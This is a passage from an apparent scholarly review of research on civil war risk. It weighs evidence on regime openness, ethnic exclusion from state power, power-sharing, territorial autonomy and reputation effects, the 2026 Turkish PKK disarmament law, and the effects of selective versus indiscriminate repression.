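Fjelde, Knutsen and Nygård (2020), in *Which Institutions Matter?*, used V-Dem data to separate two kinds of constraint on a leader. Vertical constraints come from the population, chiefly through competitive elections in which most citizens can vote, as The World's *Checking Democratic Peace* (2021) explains. Horizontal constraints come from other powerful groups, through a capable parliament or independent courts. They argue that both kinds make it easier for leaders to make promises that potential rebels can believe, which would ease the commitment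 problem. The risk of civil war was clearly lower only where both kinds existed. Without a capable parliament or independent courts, freer and fairer elections did not reduce the risk.

That appears to contradict the steady fall in risk that Krishnarajan and colleagues found as elections became cleaner. But countries with clean elections usually also have independent courts, which V-Dem's electoral index leaves out, so some of the fall attributed to elections may be due to courts. The theory also explains why elections alone might not help. A minority that expects to lose every vote gains little from a fair count, but a court that can strike down the winner's laws gives it some protection.

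### Being partly open and becoming more open

Democracy Works' *Between Democracy and Autocracy* (2024), a podcast interview with Barbara Walter, describes anocracies as countries usually on their way up to democracy or down to autocracy. This popular account conflates how open a country is with whether it is changing. Mexico stayed partly open for decades without changing much, under a dominant party that allowed some opposition. A harsh autocracy can also become milder without becoming partly open.

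Krishnarajan and colleagues review several reasons why political opening might provoke war. Reform brings people into politics faster than weak institutions can deal with them, and threatened elites may stir up nationalism to keep their following. Losing candidates can reject the election result. Where the winner takes everything, a minority that is sure to lose may prefer to fight. One reform also tends to raise demands for another, and violence may follow if the government refuses.

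Gleditsch and Ruggeri's figures allow a simple comparison between this kind of change and irregular changes of leader, in which one leader replaces another outside the rules.

| Recent political change | Country-years | New conflicts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular change of leader | 253 | 30 | 12% |
| No irregular change of leader | 6,818 | 250 | 4% |
| Democracy to autocracy | 46 | 6 | 13% |
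| Autocracy to democracy | 87 | 5 | 6% |
| Neither | 6,833 | 258 | 4% |

Coups and violent overthrows look far more dangerous than democratisation, and in the regressions they roughly double the odds of conflict. Ethiopia shows why. After the Marxist officers known as the Derg overthrew Emperor Haile Selassie in September 1974, they fought among themselves, killed the first two heads of state who followed him, and did not introduce democracy. Several rebel organisations that predated the coup saw that the regime was weak and stepped up their attacks, and the Uppsala data record a civil war from January 1976.

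The table is less informative about democratisation. Five conflicts in 87 country-years are compatible with a true rate from about 2 to 13 per cent. More importantly, Gleditsch and Ruggeri counted a transition only when a country crossed a Polity score of 6. A dictator who legalises opposition parties and moves the country from −8 to 0 has made something much like a partial concession, but that year appears in the table under "neither". Krishnarajan and colleagues, who measured change with V-Dem, report that their results, which they did not print, largely agree with an earlier finding by Cederman, Hug and Krebs that moves towards democracy lead to civil war more often than moves towards autocracy.

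*Changing Lanes or Stuck in the Middle* (2010) finds that anocracies face the greatest danger in their first years. This is compatible with Hegre and colleagues' findings, since the risk could fall as an anocracy ages but remain higher than in an old autocracy.

### Parties and legislatures under autocrats

Some autocracies score as less autocratic because they have a parliament or more than one party, but these institutions may not loosen the ruler's control. A ruler can co-opt potential opponents by giving them offices, spending or a forum so that they benefit from the regime, even where nobody is free to organise against the government. For example, a regional leader with a seat in a one-party parliament has a salary and some influence over local budgets, and could lose both if the regime falls.

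*Authoritarian Institutions and the Survival of Autocrats* (Gandhi and Przeworski 2007) argues that autocrats create institutions such as legislatures when they need cooperation from outsiders or fear rebellion, and that those who do so stay in power longer. Tenure does not measure peace, because insiders often remove autocrats without a rebellion. The argument also implies that simple comparisons would understate any effect legislatures have in preventing rebellion, because threatened rulers are more likely to create them.

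Fjelde (2008), in *Non-Democratic Governance and the Onset of Civil War, 1972–2003*, set out two rival predictions for 191 countries. If parties and elections in autocracies are just for show and a sign of weakness, the more liberal autocracies should have more civil wars. If they help a government make credible promises, the more liberal autocracies should have fewer. In the published version, *Generals, Dictators, and Kings* (2010), single-party regimes had a lower risk of conflict than either military regimes or multiparty autocracies, so neither prediction was wholly right. A ruling party seems to protect a regime, but legal opposition parties may not add to that protection.

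This can be reconciled with the Lexical Index results because the studies used different comparison groups. Bartusevičius and Skaaning compared multi-party autocracies with autocracies that hold no elections, while Fjelde compared them with single-party regimes. The risk of conflict in multi-party autocracies could easily fall between the risks in those two groups.

### Partial concession or weak states

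The evidence for the right side of the inverted U, where established democracies are safer than half-open regimes, is much stronger than the evidence for the left side, where closed autocracies are safer than half-open ones. A ruler who refused to legalise an opposition party because of the curve would be relying on the weaker side. Hegre's review *Democracy and Armed Conflict* (2014) finds that the right side largely holds up. Basedau (2026) reviewed 66 cross-national studies, mainly from the past decade, and found that durable liberal democracies tend to be peaceful and hybrid regimes more prone to conflict, though the effect is modest and depends on other conditions. Merkel's *Democracy as a Security Asset* (2026) also rates the evidence for this comparison as strong, but it was written for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, which exists to promote democracy. The curve covers only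 civil war, and *Political Violence in Democracies* (Ruggeri, Daxecker and Prasad 2025) notes that terrorists attack democracies more often than stable autocracies.

Studies disagree on whether partly open regimes face more rebellion than closed autocracies. Polity data show that they do, but partly because of how Polity treats factional violence and collapsed states. The Lexical Index shows the reverse. The V-Dem freedom ratings also show more rebellion in partly open regimes, and they are the best evidence that letting people organise without meeting their demands is dangerous.

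But a country can have half-free politics for reasons other than concession. An elected president may have closed newspapers, a coup may have left nobody firmly in charge, or an earlier war may have weakened democracy. Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, found that democracy declines as soon as a conflict begins, keeps eroding for nearly a decade and does not recover, though only in some settings, including first-time conflicts and wars within states. Countries that have had one civil war often have another, so a middling democracy score before the second war may be a result of the first. Leaving out the years of fighting, as most studies do, does not solve this problem.

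Governments that conceded may have done so because they were already weak. Elites who expect a revolution have reason to offer a partial opening, and challengers who see that weakness have reason to rebel whatever the elites offer.

State weakness and instability probably explain more of the inverted U than partial concession does. Irregular changes of leader predict conflict well, and they can happen without any political opening. Partial concession probably still carries some risk, mainly of small conflicts. For a government that does open up, the finding about parliaments and courts is more useful than the inverted U, because it concerns whether opponents can rely on the concessions they have been given.

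The curve is a particularly poor guide to concessions to one group. Apartheid South Africa held competitive elections for its white minority and denied the vote to the black majority. Its Polity score fell between autocracy and democracy, although hardly anyone there lived under a partly open regime.

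## Excluding ethnic groups from state power and admitting them

Researchers need data on each ethnic group's access to state power to test whether excluding a group makes rebellion more likely. A country's democracy score does not show this. Most of the evidence comes from the Ethnic Power Relations dataset, which covers every ethnic group that has an organisation claiming to represent it in national politics or that the state discriminates against politically.

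### Grades of access to the executive

Nearly a hundred country experts helped grade the groups' access to state power. They considered the presidency, the cabinet and senior posts in the administration and the army, and gave most weight to whichever held real power. In a military dictatorship, for example, command of the army mattered most. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min (2010) used the grades to compare how often armed conflict began in the name of each kind of group between 1946 and 2005. Their unit of comparison was the group-year, which is one group observed for one year.

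| Grade | Position of the group's leaders | Group-years | New conflicts | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monopoly or dominance | Rule alone, or with token members of other groups | 3,381 | None, by definition | – |
| Senior partner | Hold the more important posts in a shared government | 2,884 | 9 | 0.31% |
| Junior partner | Hold the less important posts | 5,357 | 18 | 0.34% |
| Regional autonomy | Have no central power, but some in a province or district | 5,433 | 13 | 0.24% |
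| Powerless | Have no power at either level, though the state does not target the group | 7,482 | 45 | 0.60% |
| Discrimination | Face deliberate efforts by the state to keep the group out of both | 4,506 | 42 | 0.93% |
| Separatist autonomy | Run a territory they have declared independent | 476 | 19 | 3.99% |

Cederman and colleagues treat the last four grades as exclusion. A group that runs its own province therefore counts as excluded if it has no share in the central government.

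Exclusion from state power is distinct from poverty and from a lack of civil liberties. A trading minority can be richer than its neighbours and free to publish newspapers yet have nobody in the cabinet or the high command, while a poor farming people can supply half the ministers. Even the discrimination grade does not count disadvantages in schooling, hiring and credit. *Escalating Ethnic Conflict* (Rørbæk 2016) also separates exclusion from violent repression, such as torture and political imprisonment. Catholics in Northern Ireland had lacked political power for decades before the police and army used violence against their civil rights movement. If an excluded group never challenges the government, exclusion can last for years without open conflict.

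### How much exclusion raises the risk

Before any adjustment, conflict began in 0.66 per cent of group-years for excluded groups and 0.23 per cent for included ones. The included rate is low partly because it covers groups that ruled alone and so could not rebel against the government. Among senior and junior partners, the rate was 0.33 per cent, half that of excluded groups. The regression leaves out groups that ruled alone and adjusts for group size, past conflict, and the country's income and population. After these adjustments, excluded groups were about three times as likely as the remaining included groups to enter a conflict.

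Groups whose status had fallen in the previous two years were 5.3 times as likely to enter a conflict, while groups with an earlier conflict were 2.4 times as likely. Cederman and colleagues attribute the effect of losing power to resentment, which leaders can turn into support for reversing the loss. But a group that has just left government may also have officers, money and contacts that a long-excluded group lacks. A ruler may also have dismissed the group's ministers because a revolt already seemed likely.

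The regression coefficients can also be used to estimate the risk of admitting a group and later expelling it. Compared with a partner whose status hasn't fallen, a long-excluded group has about 3.4 times the odds of conflict, and a newly expelled one about 17 times. If a year as a partner counts as one unit of risk, ten years in government followed by two years after expulsion total about 44 units, while twelve years of continuous exclusion total about 41. On these figures, a decade of inclusion doesn't reduce overall risk if it ends in expulsion, although the calculation would exaggerate the danger if rulers mainly expel groups that were about to rebel anyway.

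In *Ethnic Politics and Armed Conflict* (2009), Wimmer, Cederman and Min used the same dataset to compare 155 countries. When the excluded share of the population rises from 6 to 32 per cent, the estimated probability of a new ethnic conflict rises by a relative 25 per cent, for example from 1.6 to 2 per cent a year. A comparable change in income per head alters the risk by 22 per cent. Once the regressions accounted for exclusion, linguistically diverse countries were no more prone to armed conflict in general, though they still had more secessionist rebellions.

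Cederman, Gleditsch and Buhaug developed the theory in a 2013 book on civil wars since 1945. *Does Ethnopolitical Exclusion Cause Civil War Onset via Grievances?* summarises their argument that exclusion creates a shared sense of injustice, leaders then mobilise the group around it, and war becomes more likely if the government ignores or represses their demands. The book found a strong association between exclusion and war but, according to the article, did little to rule out reverse causation.

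### Grievance or opportunity

Fearon and Laitin (2002), in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, had concluded nearly the opposite, that grievances are too common to explain something as rare as civil war. They identified 122 civil wars in 161 countries between 1945 and 1999, and left 13 anticolonial wars out of their main analysis. Most of the civil wars were insurgencies, in which a few hundred or a few thousand lightly armed fighters operated from the countryside. Such rebels are at first much weaker than the government and survive only if it can't find them, so they argue that the most important factor is whether the state has competent police and reliable information about its villages.

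"Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War" (Fearon and Laitin, 2003) tested the grievance explanation with measures of democracy, civil liberties, income inequality, whether the state favoured one religion, and whether it denied official recognition to a language spoken by at least 5 per cent of the population. None of these clearly predicted civil war among countries with similar incomes. Lower income strongly predicted it. With other conditions at their median, a country near the bottom of the income range had a 17.7 per cent chance of a civil war starting within ten years, against 10.7 per cent at the median income and less than 1 per cent near the top. The odds were also 5.4 times as high in a state's first two years of independence, and 70 per cent higher after recent political instability.

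None of the grievance measures records who governs. A state could recognise every language and favour no religion while one small group filled the cabinet and the officer corps. Fearon and Laitin would find little discrimination there, but the Ethnic Power Relations coders would find most of the population excluded. Conversely, a state with an official religion that shared its ministries among several groups could show discrimination but little exclusion.

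Wimmer and colleagues repeated their analysis with Fearon and Laitin's list of wars, and the excluded share of the population still predicted civil war after they accounted for income, mountains and political instability, so the disagreement does not come from using different lists. When Cederman and colleagues compared groups within the same country, excluded groups still had nearly four times the odds of conflict. A weak national police force cannot by itself explain why one group in a country fights and another does not. Geography might, because a group in remote hills could be easier to leave out of government and better placed to hide fighters, but the 2010 study had no data on where groups lived.

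The power grades may be biased by hindsight, because experts graded each group's past status knowing whether it later rebelled. Fearon and Laitin warn that grievance is hard to measure without the same bias. For years in which a group's status changed and a conflict began, the coders used its status before the outbreak, but they still knew that a conflict had followed. *Socially relevant ethnic groups* adds that the dataset lacks comparison groups that never mobilised politically. If many groups have neither power nor an organisation to represent them, leaving them out would make powerless groups look more rebellious than they are.

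Fearon, Kasara and Laitin later proposed using the ethnicity of the head of state, a measure that requires less judgement. Wimmer and colleagues object that, without special corrections, this measure would classify Georgians as the dominant group in the Soviet Union under Stalin.

On balance, exclusion does seem to multiply the risk of conflict, but that risk is small to begin with. More than 99 per cent of the group-years of exclusion passed without a new conflict, so Fearon and Laitin are right that grievance alone cannot predict where war will start. Each side explains the income result differently, so it does not settle the dispute. Fearon and Laitin think richer states police their territory better, while Wimmer and colleagues think richer states can afford to buy off protest leaders.

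### Using colonial rule to test the effect of inclusion

A problem with all these comparisons is that governments choose which groups to admit. Wucherpfennig and colleagues therefore looked for groups that held power at independence for reasons unrelated to how likely they were to rebel later, and identified colonial rule as a possible reason.

Britain and France both governed their colonies through local intermediaries. The British usually worked through traditional rulers, who kept their followers and strengthened their own position, while the French tended to appoint people for their loyalty and concentrated decisions in the colonial capital. When a British colony became independent, groups far from the coast still had established leaders and so had a good chance of entering government. Such groups were at a greater disadvantage in French colonies.

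The instrument combines distance from the coast with British rule. It uses only the difference between the British and French empires in how much remoteness mattered, so it does not assume that remote groups are like coastal ones or that British colonies are like French ones. These invented figures illustrate this.

| Empire | In government at independence: coastal groups | In government at independence: remote groups | Later conflict: coastal groups | Later conflict: remote groups |
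|---|---|---|---|---|
| British | 70% | 60% | 10% | 16% |
| French | 70% | 30% | 10% | 22% |

Remoteness reduces inclusion by 10 percentage points under the British and 40 under the French, a difference of 30. It raises conflict by 6 points under the British and 12 under the French, a difference of 6. If the empires' methods changed the effect of remoteness on conflict only through inclusion, then inclusion lowers the risk of conflict by 6 ÷ 0.30 = 20 percentage points.

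The real study covered 167 groups in Africa and Asia and used a pair of linked regressions instead of this division. It found that inclusion reduced conflict by more than an ordinary comparison suggested. This implies the groups in government tended to be the more dangerous ones, which made inclusion look less effective than it was.

Wucherpfennig and Cederman (2022), in *Pre-Colonial and Colonial Origins of Inclusive Peace*, ran a related test on 111 African groups. Instead of distance, they used whether a group had a centralised state before colonisation, since the British could rule through such states and the French tended to undermine them. The ordinary estimate of the effect of inclusion was −0.16, too small to distinguish from zero, and the instrumented estimate was −1.36. These are probit coefficients. For a group with a 30 per cent chance of conflict if excluded, they imply that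 inclusion would reduce the chance to about 25 per cent on the ordinary estimate and 3 per cent on the instrumented one. The margin of error on the 3 per cent figure runs from almost zero to about 20 per cent.

This fits the original result but adds only modest support for it. The new estimate is more than eight times the ordinary estimate, and Lal and colleagues' replications suggest that gaps this large often come from weak or invalid instruments. In the joint model that produced the new estimate, the instrument's link to inclusion was not statistically significant. The result therefore depends heavily on the form of the model, and Wucherpfennig and Cederman call it preliminary.

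McAlexander (2020) questioned whether colonial methods explain who gained power. Comparing British colonies with one another, he found that remote groups did worse where customary courts heard a larger share of cases, the reverse of what that explanation seemed to predict. He suggested that policies during decolonisation mattered more. Wucherpfennig and Cederman replied that a colony's average share of customary court cases doesn't show which groups the British ruled indirectly. They also cited research on 124 West African polities, which found that after 30 years of colonial rule, traditional lines of succession were half as likely to survive under the French as under the British. This supports the view that the empires differed well before independence.

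The instrument would also fail if colonial rule affected later conflict by another route. Blanton, Athow and Mason (2001), in *Colonial Style and Post-Colonial Ethnic Conflict in Africa*, argue that the two empires left fundamentally different systems of ethnic stratification, with different legacies for conflict. France also kept protecting friendly governments after independence. Fearon and Laitin count only two civil war onsets before 1990 in France's 16 former colonies in sub-Saharan Africa, or 0.4 per 100 country-years, against 2.3 in the region's other states. The regressions already allow for a general difference between the empires, so such a difference does not bias the estimate. The estimate would be biased if French protection deterred remote groups more than coastal ones. Protection would then have prevented some of the conflict that exclusion would otherwise have caused, and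 the true benefit of inclusion would be larger than the estimate.

In *Sharing Power, Securing Peace?* (2022), Cederman, Hug and Wucherpfennig extend this research to power-sharing before and after conflict. In the earlier draft paper, Wucherpfennig argues that governments share power where renewed war is most likely, and reports that one in four ethnic groups that had fought experienced renewed violence within ten years. Wucherpfennig predicts that concessions will be most common in newly independent states and where the two sides are about equally strong.

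### The danger of a coup

Roessler objects that sharing power can threaten the ruler's own survival. A coup needs only a few people with access to troops and the presidential palace, while rebels have to raise an army and reach the capital. A ruler may therefore prefer to keep dangerous rivals out of government, even if that makes civil war more likely.

Suppose a rival inside the government has a 10 per cent chance of attempting a coup each year, and half of all attempts succeed. The ruler's yearly risk of losing power is then 5 per cent. If the ruler excludes the rival, the chance of a rebellion is 20 per cent a year, but only one rebellion in ten succeeds, so the risk falls to 2 per cent. Exclusion is safer for the ruler, but if a coup attempt kills 50 people and a rebellion kills 5,000, exclusion raises the expected number of deaths from 5 to 1,000 a year.

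Roessler's evidence is that rulers south of the Sahara tend to exclude the groups that threaten them most, which would make exclusion look more dangerous in simple comparisons than it is. The colonial-rule studies suggest the opposite bias, including the one limited to Africa, where unmeasured traits that favoured inclusion also favoured conflict. But they concern governments at independence, when colonial institutions still shaped who came to power, while Roessler's rulers were choosing whether to keep partners who could overthrow them. Both patterns could be real, and the estimates from independence may not apply to an established ruler who is deciding whether to admit a rival.

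Partners in government sometimes turn on each other. Cameroon had a coup in 1984 after power shifted from the Fulani-dominated government of President Ahidjo to that of Paul Biya, a Beti. In Burundi in 1991, rebels claiming to represent the Hutu majority took up arms against a Tutsi-dominated power-sharing government. Wimmer and colleagues found that each additional group in a governing coalition raised the odds of armed conflict between partners by about 40 per cent, but this estimate is based on only 20 conflicts worldwide.

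Even so, coalition partners fought less often than excluded groups. If powerless groups and those facing discrimination had entered conflicts at the same rate as coalition partners, they would have entered about 39 between 1946 and 2005 instead of 87. Including them might have prevented fewer conflicts than this difference implies, because rulers may have kept out the groups most likely to fight. The data also omit coups that killed fewer than 25 people, so they understate the danger to rulers. They understate the danger to everyone else much less, because these coups kill far fewer people than most civil wars.

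Roessler's argument therefore mainly weakens the case for advising rulers to include ethnic groups. It gives less reason to doubt that inclusion reduces the risk of civil war, though it suggests that some estimates of that reduction are too high. It also helps explain why rulers keep excluding groups despite the well-known risk of rebellion.

Admitting one group usually means that another loses power, and the losing group may be the one that fights. In Togo, President Eyadéma had long favoured his own group, the Kabré, in the army and administration. Under pressure to democratise, he agreed to share power in 1991. Although the Kabré remained the senior partner, Eyadéma and his circle in the army launched a coup later that year, according to Cederman and colleagues.

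## Autonomy and other concessions to separatists

A government can give a group power over its own region, either in addition to a place in the central government or instead of one. In the 2010 comparison of ethnic groups, those with only regional autonomy entered new conflicts less often than partners in government. But autonomy is also distrusted, because the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia gave ethnic groups their own territories and both broke up in the early 1990s, with some violence.

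Barter (2024), in *Understanding Self-Government*, defines territorial autonomy as special self-government for a minority concentrated in one territory, and notes that researchers often study it as a form of decentralisation. But decentralisation does not always give a minority autonomy. If a country lets all its provinces run their own schools, a minority that makes up a tenth of the population in each province gains no government of its own. Autonomy also differs from a share of power in the central government. The Hungarians of Vojvodina, in the former Yugoslavia, had self-rule but no regular share in the national executive. Independence goes further than either and is harder to undo, since a government can withdraw autonomy by law but can retake an independent country only by force.

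In *SDM*, Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018) listed 464 movements in 120 countries between 1945 and 2012 that claimed more self-rule for an ethnic or regional group. The claims range from land rights or tax powers to independence. Only 150 movements became violent, on average after more than six years. Sambanis and colleagues also recorded what governments did in a random sample of 106 movements, and found 303 concessions: 242 on autonomy, 51 on cultural rights such as language, and ten on independence.

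### Whether other groups are watching

Some governments fight long wars over regions they could have kept by granting self-rule. In *Reputation and Civil War* (2009), Walter argues that they do so to deter other groups from seeking to secede. On this account, Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to show its other minorities that it would meet secession with force.

Bormann and Savun, in *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War*, set out the four premises of Walter's argument. The government must expect more groups to make demands after the first. Those groups must resemble the first one closely enough to judge their own prospects from how it was treated. They must also be able to see what the government does, and be unsure how determined it is, since otherwise they would learn nothing from watching. If all four premises hold, even a government that would willingly concede to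 one group has a reason to fight it.

Suppose a government loses 20 by granting a region autonomy and 50 by fighting a war to prevent it. If only one region wants autonomy, the government should concede. If three do, it loses 60 by conceding to all of them, so it does better to fight the first if that deters the other two. If a war deters each of the others only half the time, and the government concedes to those that still demand autonomy, fighting is better only when there are at least five regions. If this reasoning is right, governments will refuse autonomy more often where there are more potential separatists and where their land is worth more.

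Walter (2006), in *Building Reputation*, tested both predictions on separatist movements between 1956 and 2002. The main regression covered 86 movements in 51 countries, each graded by the largest concession it ever received: none, a reform that didn't involve territory, autonomy or independence. Walter used the number of ethnic groups in a country as a proxy for the number of future challengers. Governments conceded less where there were more groups and where the combined value of those groups' land was higher, though the land result held only on some measures of value. In a companion article, *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede*, Walter (2006) argued that groups decide whether to challenge a government partly by looking at its earlier concessions.

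Sambanis and colleagues found two problems with Walter's data on governments. The first is that Walter's list left out most separatist movements and over-represented violent ones. Their own list has 450 movements for the same period. The second is that they and Walter graded accommodation very differently. For the 51 movements that appear both on Walter's list and in their random sample, Walter recorded no accommodation in 59 per cent of cases, while Sambanis and colleagues recorded none in 4 per cent.

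Part of that gap comes from differing definitions. Sambanis and colleagues counted a 1996 accord with Mexico's Maya as a concession on autonomy, though the eventual law fell well short of the government's promises. Walter may have counted only concessions that governments fully carried out. Since a promise alone is not a concession, the fairer comparison uses a second, stricter set of grades, which counts only concessions that governments largely put into practice. On those grades, 16 per cent of the movements received nothing, still far below 59 per cent. Much of the remaining difference looks like error. Walter recorded no accommodation for the Nagas, who received their own Indian state in 1963, or for the Eritreans, who became independent.

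Sambanis and colleagues then re-ran Walter's regression with their own grades for the shared movements and changed nothing else. The coefficient on the number of ethnic groups shrank from −0.10 to −0.04 with the broad grades and −0.01 with the strict ones, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Missing data excluded 16 of the 51 shared movements, so new grades for at most 35 movements were enough to remove the result. Dropping India also halves the original coefficient, because India is the most ethnically diverse country in the data and accounts for almost a tenth of the movements. In a new regression on 101 movements from 1945 to 2012, governments with more ethnic groups were, if anything, more willing to concede.

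So little evidence remains that governments refuse concessions because they have many potential separatists. They may still worry about precedent in narrower circumstances, such as when the next challenger is about as strong as the current one. Other groups may also be watching what governments concede, even if governments don't take that into account.

Bormann and Savun tested whether granting autonomy to one ethnic group affects whether others rebel, using data on 723 groups in 120 states between 1946 and 2013. After a government granted autonomy to a group that had fought for it, only groups with neither autonomy nor a share in central government became more likely to rebel. Their yearly risk rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year, and the effect had almost disappeared after ten years. Autonomy granted without a war had no visible effect on other groups, though the estimate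 is too imprecise to rule one out. Governments that concede after a war may be weak, and other groups may respond to that weakness rather than to the concession.

India fits the pattern. In the 1950s, Nehru's government granted linguistic states to largely peaceful movements and refused to deal with violent ones. More groups then asked for states, but they did not form armed organisations. Indira Gandhi's government began to negotiate with extremists in the late 1960s, and violent movements spread in the north-east. A rebel leader from the Bodo people said in 1989 that the government negotiated only with groups that showed force. If this is right, a government worried about precedent should concede early, because giving way only after a group rebels shows other groups that rebellion works.

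### Concessions to divided movements

The number of ethnic groups in a country also can't explain why its government concedes to one movement and not to another. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, examined divisions within the movements, many of which contain several parties or armed factions with different aims. Cunningham found that divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and that the rate rose with the number of divisions. One might have expected governments to play the factions off against each other and give them nothing.

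Cunningham (2015) gives two reasons why a government would make a limited offer to a separatist movement with several factions. The government doesn't know what the group as a whole would settle for, and it can find out by seeing who accepts. The offer also strengthens moderates, who can show their followers that negotiation brought results.

Concessions to divided movements seem less effective at ending the dispute than concessions to united ones. In 1996, the Moro National Liberation Front signed an autonomy agreement with the Philippine government, but the more radical Moro Islamic Liberation Front rejected it and fought on. Cunningham (2013), in *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining*, also found that divided movements are much more likely to end up in civil war. Governments therefore make many of their concessions to the movements that are hardest to satisfy, which makes concessions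 in general look less useful than they are. Cunningham's 2011 article relied on the older lists of movements that Sambanis and colleagues criticise, so its findings may hold better for violent movements than for peaceful ones.

### Autonomy before and after a first war

If early concessions work better than late ones, autonomy should reduce the risk of conflict more for groups that have never fought the government than for groups that have. *Territorial Autonomy in the Shadow of Conflict* (Cederman, Hug and colleagues, 2015) tested this on the outbreak of territorial conflicts between 1946 and 2009. The last two columns of the table convert the paper's regression coefficients into odds of conflict, compared with a group that has the same history of fighting or peace but neither autonomy nor central power.

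| What the group has | Group-years | New conflicts | Yearly rate | Odds before a first conflict | Odds after one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10,490 | 100 | 0.95% | – | – |
| Autonomy only | 5,073 | 23 | 0.45% | 74% lower | 23% lower |
| Autonomy and central power | 1,635 | 10 | 0.61% | 73% lower | 62% lower |
| Central power only | 6,291 | 3 | 0.05% | 94% lower | 91% lower |

Autonomy alone is associated with much lower odds of rebellion before a first conflict. After a first conflict, the odds are 23 per cent lower with autonomy alone, a difference too small to distinguish from no effect. Central power is associated with lower odds in both periods, although the figures for central power alone are based on only three conflicts.

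Cederman and colleagues conclude that autonomy can still help after a war if the group also has a share in central government. But the table offers little evidence that autonomy contributes much to that result. Groups with both autonomy and central power had more conflict than groups with central power alone, perhaps because groups with both tend to live in larger and more ethnically complex states. After a war, the difference between having both and having only autonomy could also be due to chance.

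This pattern may also explain an apparently contradictory result in Bormann and Savun's regressions, where groups with autonomy are somewhat more likely to rebel. Bormann and Savun estimate a single effect for all autonomous groups, but in the table autonomy goes with less conflict among groups without central power and more conflict among groups with it.

Autonomy could come too late for several reasons. People who have lost relatives to the army may not trust the government to keep a promise, and the movement may have split into factions, some of which will accept only independence. A regional government also gives separatists offices and revenue that they can use to prepare for another war. In Nagaland and Manipur, armed groups kept fighting and raised their demands after India made both territories full states.

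If governments grant autonomy because they expect trouble, autonomy would also look less effective than it is. To address this, Cederman and colleagues used colonial rule as an instrument, as in the studies of inclusion, but combined it with group size. Only fairly large groups can credibly demand self-rule, so a group's size should have improved its chances of autonomy more in former British colonies than in the more centralised French ones. The ordinary estimate of autonomy's effect was −0.15, indistinguishable from zero, and the instrumented estimate was −0.94.

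That is weak evidence that simple comparisons understate the benefit of autonomy. The instrument's link to autonomy was barely detectable, so the larger estimate may be inflated. The instrument would also fail if large groups in British colonies found it easier to enter the central government, because that reduces conflict by itself. And the sample was too small to separate autonomy granted before a war from autonomy granted after one, the distinction that matters most here.

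These figures cover only rebellion against the state. Juon (2024), in *Territorial autonomy*, describes a growing concern that autonomy shifts violence to the regional level, where communities clash over who controls the new government and its money. Aceh, in Indonesia, is one example. A minority inside an autonomous region may be no safer than the region's majority was before autonomy.

### When governments take autonomy back

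Withdrawing a group's autonomy appears to be more dangerous than never granting it. In Cederman and colleagues' data, groups that had lost autonomy in the previous two years had about six times the odds of starting a territorial conflict, compared with otherwise similar groups that had not. The margin of error is wide, from less than twice the odds to more than 20 times. Other losses of status, such as the loss of central power, had a smaller effect on territorial conflict, and this effect could be due to chance.

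Some critics of autonomy may therefore be blaming it for wars that began when a government tried to abolish it. But governments may abolish autonomy because they expect a rebellion, in which case part of the sixfold difference would have existed anyway.

Kosovo, a mostly Albanian province of Serbia, lost its autonomy in 1990 under Slobodan Milošević. Its Albanian leaders at first organised a peaceful campaign, with their own schools and clinics, and full-scale war began only in 1998. A measure that covers only the two years after autonomy is revoked does not connect that war with the revocation. Most violent separatist movements begin peacefully, so a government that revokes autonomy and sees no fighting for several years can't conclude that its decision won't lead to violence.

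Reversals are common. Sambanis and colleagues recorded 242 autonomy concessions in their sample and 143 occasions on which governments restricted autonomy. Separatists therefore have good grounds to doubt an offer of self-rule, which is an example of the commitment problem.

### The PKK and Turkey

The conflict between Turkey and the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) is now a test of whether a separatist war can end without autonomy. The PKK took up arms in 1984, at first for an independent Kurdish state and later for self-rule, and the conflict has killed more than 40,000 people. In May 2025 the PKK announced that it would disarm and disband, after its jailed founder, Abdullah Öcalan, called on it to do so.

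On 10 August 2026, Turkey's parliament passed a law on disarming the PKK by 468 votes to 88. According to Xinhua's *Will the new PKK disarmament law be Türkiye's path to lasting peace?* (2026), lower-ranking members who took no part in killings or other serious crimes may return from northern Iraq. The law excludes Öcalan and other senior leaders, and The National's *Turkey passes law to dissolve PKK militant group* (2026) describes Öcalan's fate as unclear. The law deals with the fighters rather than self-rule for Kurdish areas, so it meets little of what the PKK fought for.

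The legal framework's provisions also take effect only once the authorities have verified that the PKK has dissolved and disarmed, after which the PKK will have little means of forcing the government to keep its commitments. A later parliament could repeal the provisions, but Mahmut Bozarslan, a journalist who has covered the Kurdish issue for more than 30 years, told Xinhua that a legal framework could outlast political changes better than the informal understandings behind earlier attempts.

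Even a lasting peace would not prove that autonomy was unnecessary. Turkey now works more closely with Iraq on security, and Syria has a new political order, so the PKK may have disbanded mainly because its position had worsened.

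## When repression deters and when it recruits rebels

A government that won't concede can try to make rebellion too dangerous. Whether this works depends partly on what happens to people who don't rebel. Most of a challenger's supporters would benefit from a rebel victory whether or not they fought, so they have good reason to let others take the risk. Selective repression strengthens that reason because people who stay out of dissent remain safe, while indiscriminate repression can remove it by putting them in danger too.

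Suppose an army kills 10 per cent of rebel fighters each year and 1 per cent of the villagers who stay at home. Joining the rebels then adds 9 percentage points to a villager's risk of death. If the army starts shelling villages, it may kill 12 per cent of the fighters and 8 per cent of the people at home, so joining adds only 4 points. If the fighters have good hiding places, a villager could be safer with them than at home. Someone whose brother died in the shelling may join for revenge whatever the risk.

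In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?*, Lyall (2009) traces the argument about safety to several earlier writers, including Mason and Krane, who studied death squads, and Stathis Kalyvas, who studies violence in civil wars. In a review, Kalyvas cites at least 100 studies and 45 historical cases in which collective punishment provoked more rebel violence. Siroky and Dzutsati note that scholars and strategists generally consider selective violence more effective than indiscriminate violence.

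Kalyvas argues that governments use indiscriminate violence anyway because they often don't know who the rebels are. Weak states are especially likely to have this problem. Building a network of informants takes time and money, and few people will inform on rebels if the police can't protect them. Rebels are even harder to identify in difficult terrain or where soldiers don't speak the local language.

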